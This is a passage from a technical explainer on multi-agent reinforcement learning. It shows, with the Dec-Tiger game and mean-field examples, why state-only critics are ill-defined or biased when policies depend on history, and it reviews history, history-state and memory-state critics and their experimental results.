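Now try a recursion on the state alone. It needs the probability of each joint action given the tiger's position. The players spend three steps in whichever state they start in, and they listen at two of them, so the natural choice is 2/3 for listening. The remaining 1/3 goes to opening, which is worth −12.175 on average. The joint-action value of listening then satisfies

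$$Q(s, \text{listen}) = -2 + \tfrac23\, Q(s, \text{listen}) + \tfrac13 \times (-12.175),$$

and the solution is −18.175. In this equation the players listen again with probability 2/3 after every listen, so they listen three times on average. The real players listen exactly twice, which accounts for the difference of 2.

The same equations give a state value of $\tfrac23 \times (-18.175) + \tfrac13 \times (-12.175) = -16.175$. This is correct at the start, as Laroche and colleagues' result on discounted visits implies, but not after that. The next table gives the true value of several joint histories under the policy. The state-only value is −16.175 in every row.

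| What the players have heard | Chance that the tiger is on the left | What they do next | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | Listen | −16.175 |
| Both heard left, once | 0.970 | Listen | −1.00 |
| One heard left, the other right | 0.5 | Listen | −52.67 |
| Both heard left, twice | 0.999 | Both open right | 19.93 |
| Each heard left once and right once | 0.5 | Each opens a random door | −57.5 |
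| Player 1 heard left twice, player 2 right twice | 0.5 | Open different doors | −100 |

### Which step of the derivation fails

The derivation in the investment game weights joint actions by $\pi(a \mid s)$ and replaces the remaining expectation with $V(s')$. Both steps require the players' choices to depend on the state alone. In Dec-Tiger, when the tiger is on the left, the probability of listening is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the third, so no single number can serve as the weight. Averaging over the environment still works as before, because the tiger's position and the accuracy of the players' hearing follow fixed probabilities.

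Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, trace the problem to one term. To get the probability of an action given a state, one has to average the policy over the histories that may have led there:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid h).$$

The sum runs over histories of every length. But a history of length two can occur only at step two, so $\Pr(h \mid s)$ is defined only for a given step. They conclude that a time-independent state value $V(s)$ is generally ill-defined when the policy uses its history.

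A program that learns $V(s)$ still outputs a number, which depends on the training method. In Dec-Tiger, the average return given the tiger's position is −16.175 before the first listen, −14.175 after it and −12.175 after the second. A critic that learns from complete returns averages the three and converges to −14.175, while one that uses temporal-difference learning converges to −16.175 because it solves the state-only Bellman equation. For a stationary profile in a Markov game, the two methods give the same answer.

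Lyu and colleagues looked for a definition that always exists. The long-run frequency of an action in a state won't do, because it may never settle. Their counterexample has a single state and a player who alternates between two actions in ever longer runs, so that the frequency of one action keeps swinging between 1/3 and 1/2. They use discounted visits instead, written $\rho$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \rho(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a').$$

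This equation always has exactly one solution. The 2/3 above is $\rho$ at $\gamma = 1$, and $\rho(\text{listen} \mid s)$ is 0.70 when the players act the same way at $\gamma = 0.9$.

Even when state values are well defined, averaging them over beliefs about the state can give the wrong value for a history. Baisero and Amato prove this with two histories that produce the same beliefs but lead to different behaviour. Any average of state values over those beliefs is the same for both histories, but their true values differ. In the table, four rows have a belief of exactly 1/2, and their true values range from −16.175 to −100.

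The state value is both well defined and unbiased in one special case, when the policy uses only the latest observation and observations correspond one to one with states. Baisero and Amato remark that such a problem is really an ordinary Markov decision process. If the policy uses only the latest observation but several states can produce it, the state value is still well defined as long as the observation depends only on the current state, but it is generally biased.

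### What this does to training

Suppose both players have heard the tiger on the left twice and, contrary to the policy, both listen once more. The state-only value of doing so is −18.175 whatever they have heard. Lyu and colleagues give 19.93 as the true value, but that is the value of opening the right door immediately, $0.999 \times 20 + 0.001 \times (-50)$. The third listen has a reward of −2 and cannot change what the players do next, since they will still have heard the tiger on the left more often than on the right. The correct value is therefore 17.93. This means the state-only value is off by about 36 instead of 38, which does not affect their argument.

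The error can also reverse the ranking of two actions. When each player has heard left once and right once, a third listen breaks both ties. Each player then opens the safe door with probability 0.85, so listening is worth $-2 - 12.175 = -14.175$. Opening the same door together is worth −15, so listening is better. The state-only values wrongly rank opening together first, at −15 compared with −18.175 for listening.

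The usual weight on an action's score is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Listening does not move the tiger, so with a state-only critic this weight is −2 after every listen. It includes the penalty for listening but not the value of what the players learned. With exact values of joint histories, the weight after the first listen is 13.2 if both players hear the same side and −38.5 if they do not. Its expected value is 0, which is correct because the policy always listens at that point.

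Lyu and colleagues also use Dec-Tiger to show that the policy gradients differ. For a player who has heard left twice and opens the right door, they report an average value of −0.854 from the history critic and 4.465 from the state critic. The second number needs correcting. Opening a door ends the game, so both critics should give the immediate reward. Averaging those rewards with the probabilities listed in the paper gives about −0.87 for the state critic, which matches −0.854 up to rounding. The gradients do differ for the first listen, where the values are −16.175 and −18.175, so that action can illustrate the theorem instead.

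This player is 97% sure where the tiger is but still has an expected value of −0.854, because the partner acts on its own history and may open the other door.

### Four larger inputs that repair the equation

**Adding the time step.** Values indexed by time satisfy

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \Pr(a_{t+1} = a' \mid s_{t+1} = s')\, Q_{t+1}(s',a').$$

Every probability now refers to a definite step. In Dec-Tiger the state values at the three steps are −16.175, −14.175 and −12.175. Lyu and colleagues object that such values generalise badly from one step to another. The table shows a second limitation. At the third step the players may be in a position worth 19.93 or one worth −100, but the time-indexed value is −12.175 for both.

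**Using the joint history in place of the state.** Let $o$ be the joint observation that follows joint action $a$, and let $hao$ be the history $h$ extended by both. Then

$$Q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid h,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid hao)\, Q(hao,a'),$$

where $r(h,a)$ averages the reward over the states that are possible given $h$. The policy's probabilities are fixed numbers again, because the policy is a function of the history. At the start of Dec-Tiger, the players hear the same side with probability 0.745, so the equation reads

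$$-2 + 0.745 \times (-1.00) + 0.255 \times (-52.67) = -16.175.$$

Histories multiply quickly, however. There are 16 possible joint histories after two listens and 1,048,576 after ten.

**Using the history and the state together.** The environment's draw now produces the next state and the observations at once:

$$Q(h,s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',o} P(s',o \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid hao)\, Q(hao,s',a').$$

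The players' behavior depends on the history, and the environment's on the state. Baisero and Amato prove for one player, and Lyu and colleagues for several, that averaging the values of $h$ paired with each state, weighted by the state's probability given $h$, gives exactly the history value. After both players have heard left once, for example, the value is 0.96 if the tiger is on the left and −63.79 if it is on the right. These states have probabilities 0.970 and 0.030, so the average is −1.00.

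Baisero and Amato conjecture that adding the state helps because it works as a ready-made feature, even though the history value was already correct. A network has to learn what a long history implies about the tiger, and the state is a random sample from the beliefs that the history implies. They argue that the state does not make the target more informative, since the policy gradient depends only on the history value. On this view, any state drawn from those beliefs would work as well as the true one. The drawback is noise, since a single update uses 0.96 or −63.79 where the history critic would use −1.00.

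*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends the result beyond the full state, showing that any extra signal generated from the state can be added to the history without introducing bias. This helps when a simulator exposes only part of its state.

**Using the state and the players' memory.** Players rarely store their whole history. A neural network compresses it into a memory $z$, and updates $z$ after each action and observation by a fixed rule $u$. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that the state and this memory together give the same values as the state and the full history:

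$$V(s,z) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid z) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',o} P(s',o \mid s,a)\, V\big(s', u(z,a,o)\big) \Big].$$

The proof follows one step of play. The action depends on the past only through $z$, the next state only through $s$ and the action, the observation only through the next state, and the next memory only through $z$, the action and the observation. Given $s$ and $z$, the rest of the past therefore has no effect on future play, so the pair $(s,z)$ is an ordinary Markov state. The investment game became Markov in a similar way, when the result of its single coin toss was added to the state.

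The memory alone would not be enough, because two histories with the same memory can leave the environment in different states. Louette and colleagues prove the result for a single learner. The same argument covers several players with fixed policies if $z$ holds everyone's memory. In Dec-Tiger, a player who counts listens and reports of "left" remembers everything the policy uses. After ten listens there are 121 possible pairs of counts, compared with about a million joint histories.

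### State-only critics in experiments

Baisero and Amato tested the theory on eight navigation tasks in which a single learner has to find a piece of information and remember it. In Heaven-Hell, for instance, the learner must choose between two exits and can find out which one is good only by visiting a priest elsewhere in the maze. The researchers ran each method 20 times per task after searching for its best settings. The state-only critic was competitive only in Car-Flag. It failed completely in four tasks, converged slowly to a poor policy in two, and in one its performance collapsed partway through training. The history-state critic was among the best methods in every task, and it was the only one that learned to solve the two Heaven-Hell tasks.

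They also recorded the critics' outputs for a learner standing at the fork between the exits. The state-only critic gave the same value whether or not the learner had visited the priest. The history-state critic gave a higher value after the visit, so training could reward the detour.

In games with several players, the differences between critics are much smaller, and Lyu and colleagues found no large ones on most tasks. State-only critics were the best overall in most scenarios of the first StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used set of small battles. History-state critics did clearly better in a predator-and-prey game, especially late in training.

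Their explanation is that in many benchmarks, players can see most of what matters. A StarCraft unit sees everything within a certain radius, and enemies beyond it seldom affect what the unit should do next. Histories that lead to the same state therefore have nearly the same value, so the state-only critic loses almost nothing by merging them. In other tasks, players cannot see something important but can still do well without memory. For example, two players who must meet on a grid without seeing each other can always walk to the centre and wait. The state is also a more compact input than a history, which makes the state-only critic easier to learn, and this can outweigh a small bias.

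Later work on the benchmarks supports this explanation. Abel and Storkey (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, found that policies using only the latest observation matched policies with memory in over half of the scenarios they examined. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) likewise reports that many common benchmarks require no reasoning over time, although policies with memory did much better on the maps of SMAC-v2, the newer version of the StarCraft challenge. Good results with a state-only critic on the older benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that it would work where players have to gather information.

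Louette and colleagues trained a simulated drone to catch another using its onboard camera, in an open arena and in one with a wall that could hide the target. They expected the largest gap between critics in the arena with the wall, but over 20 runs per critic, the state-only critic was only marginally worse there than the memory-state critic. The memory-state critic matched the history-state critic's final return and learned faster, because it does not require training a second network to summarise the history. The fleeing drone followed one of four fixed behaviours, so the experiment did not test opponents who are also learning.

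Experiments on Dec-Tiger have not settled the matter. Lyu and colleagues trained players on it but compared only critics based on histories. Individual critics did better than a centralised one. Players with the centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at the first step, which is worth −15 on average. That is poor, but better than the −16.175 from listening twice and then acting separately.

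Lyu and colleagues recommend the history-state critic as the default for an unfamiliar task. In theory it gives the noisiest policy updates of the unbiased critics, but in their experiments it usually did at least as well as the others.

### Large populations: when the current crowd is not enough

A related failure occurs in games with so many players that no individual affects the whole. A *mean-field game* replaces the other players with the crowd's distribution over states and actions. Each agent then faces a decision problem whose rewards and transitions depend on its own state $x$, its action and that distribution. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) studies games where the crowd matters only through a short summary $m_t$, such as the number of drivers on each road.

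Makkar and colleagues show with a two-step example that an action value depending only on $x$, the action and the current summary may not exist. All agents start in the same place and go left or right. At the second step, an agent on the left receives a reward equal to the share of the crowd that is also there, and an agent on the right receives nothing. Going left is therefore worth 1 if the whole crowd goes left and 0 if the whole crowd goes right. The summary at the first step is 0 in both cases, and the agent's state and action are also the same, so no function of these three inputs can give both values.

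Players in this example need no memory, so the cause differs slightly from the one in Dec-Tiger. For any one crowd policy, a value indexed by time is well defined. The problem arises when a single function must give the value under several crowd policies, as it does while the crowd is learning. Both derivations fail at the last step because the input omits something that determines how other players will act, so the remaining expectation is not a function of that input.

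The repair is to supply the missing part, which here lies in the future. For a game of $H$ steps, Makkar and colleagues index values by the whole path of summaries still to come:

$$q_t(x, a, m_t, \dots, m_{H-1}) = r_t(x,a,m_t) + \sum_{x'} P_t(x' \mid x,a,m_t)\, v_{t+1}(x', m_{t+1}, \dots, m_{H-1}),$$

where $v_{t+1}$ averages $q_{t+1}$ over the agent's own policy. In the example, the path (0, 1) gives going left a value of 1 and the path (0, 0) gives it 0. The path can serve as a fixed input because one agent's deviation does not move the crowd. With two players it could not, since either player's change of action can alter everything that follows.

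Makkar and colleagues tested learned summaries in a routing game with 400 combinations of journey and route, where congestion on 56 road segments determines the rewards. With the most data, a model that learned its own summary predicted rewards better than one that ignored the crowd and one that received the full distribution over all 400 combinations. The routing game lasts a single step, so the experiment does not test the path-indexed values.
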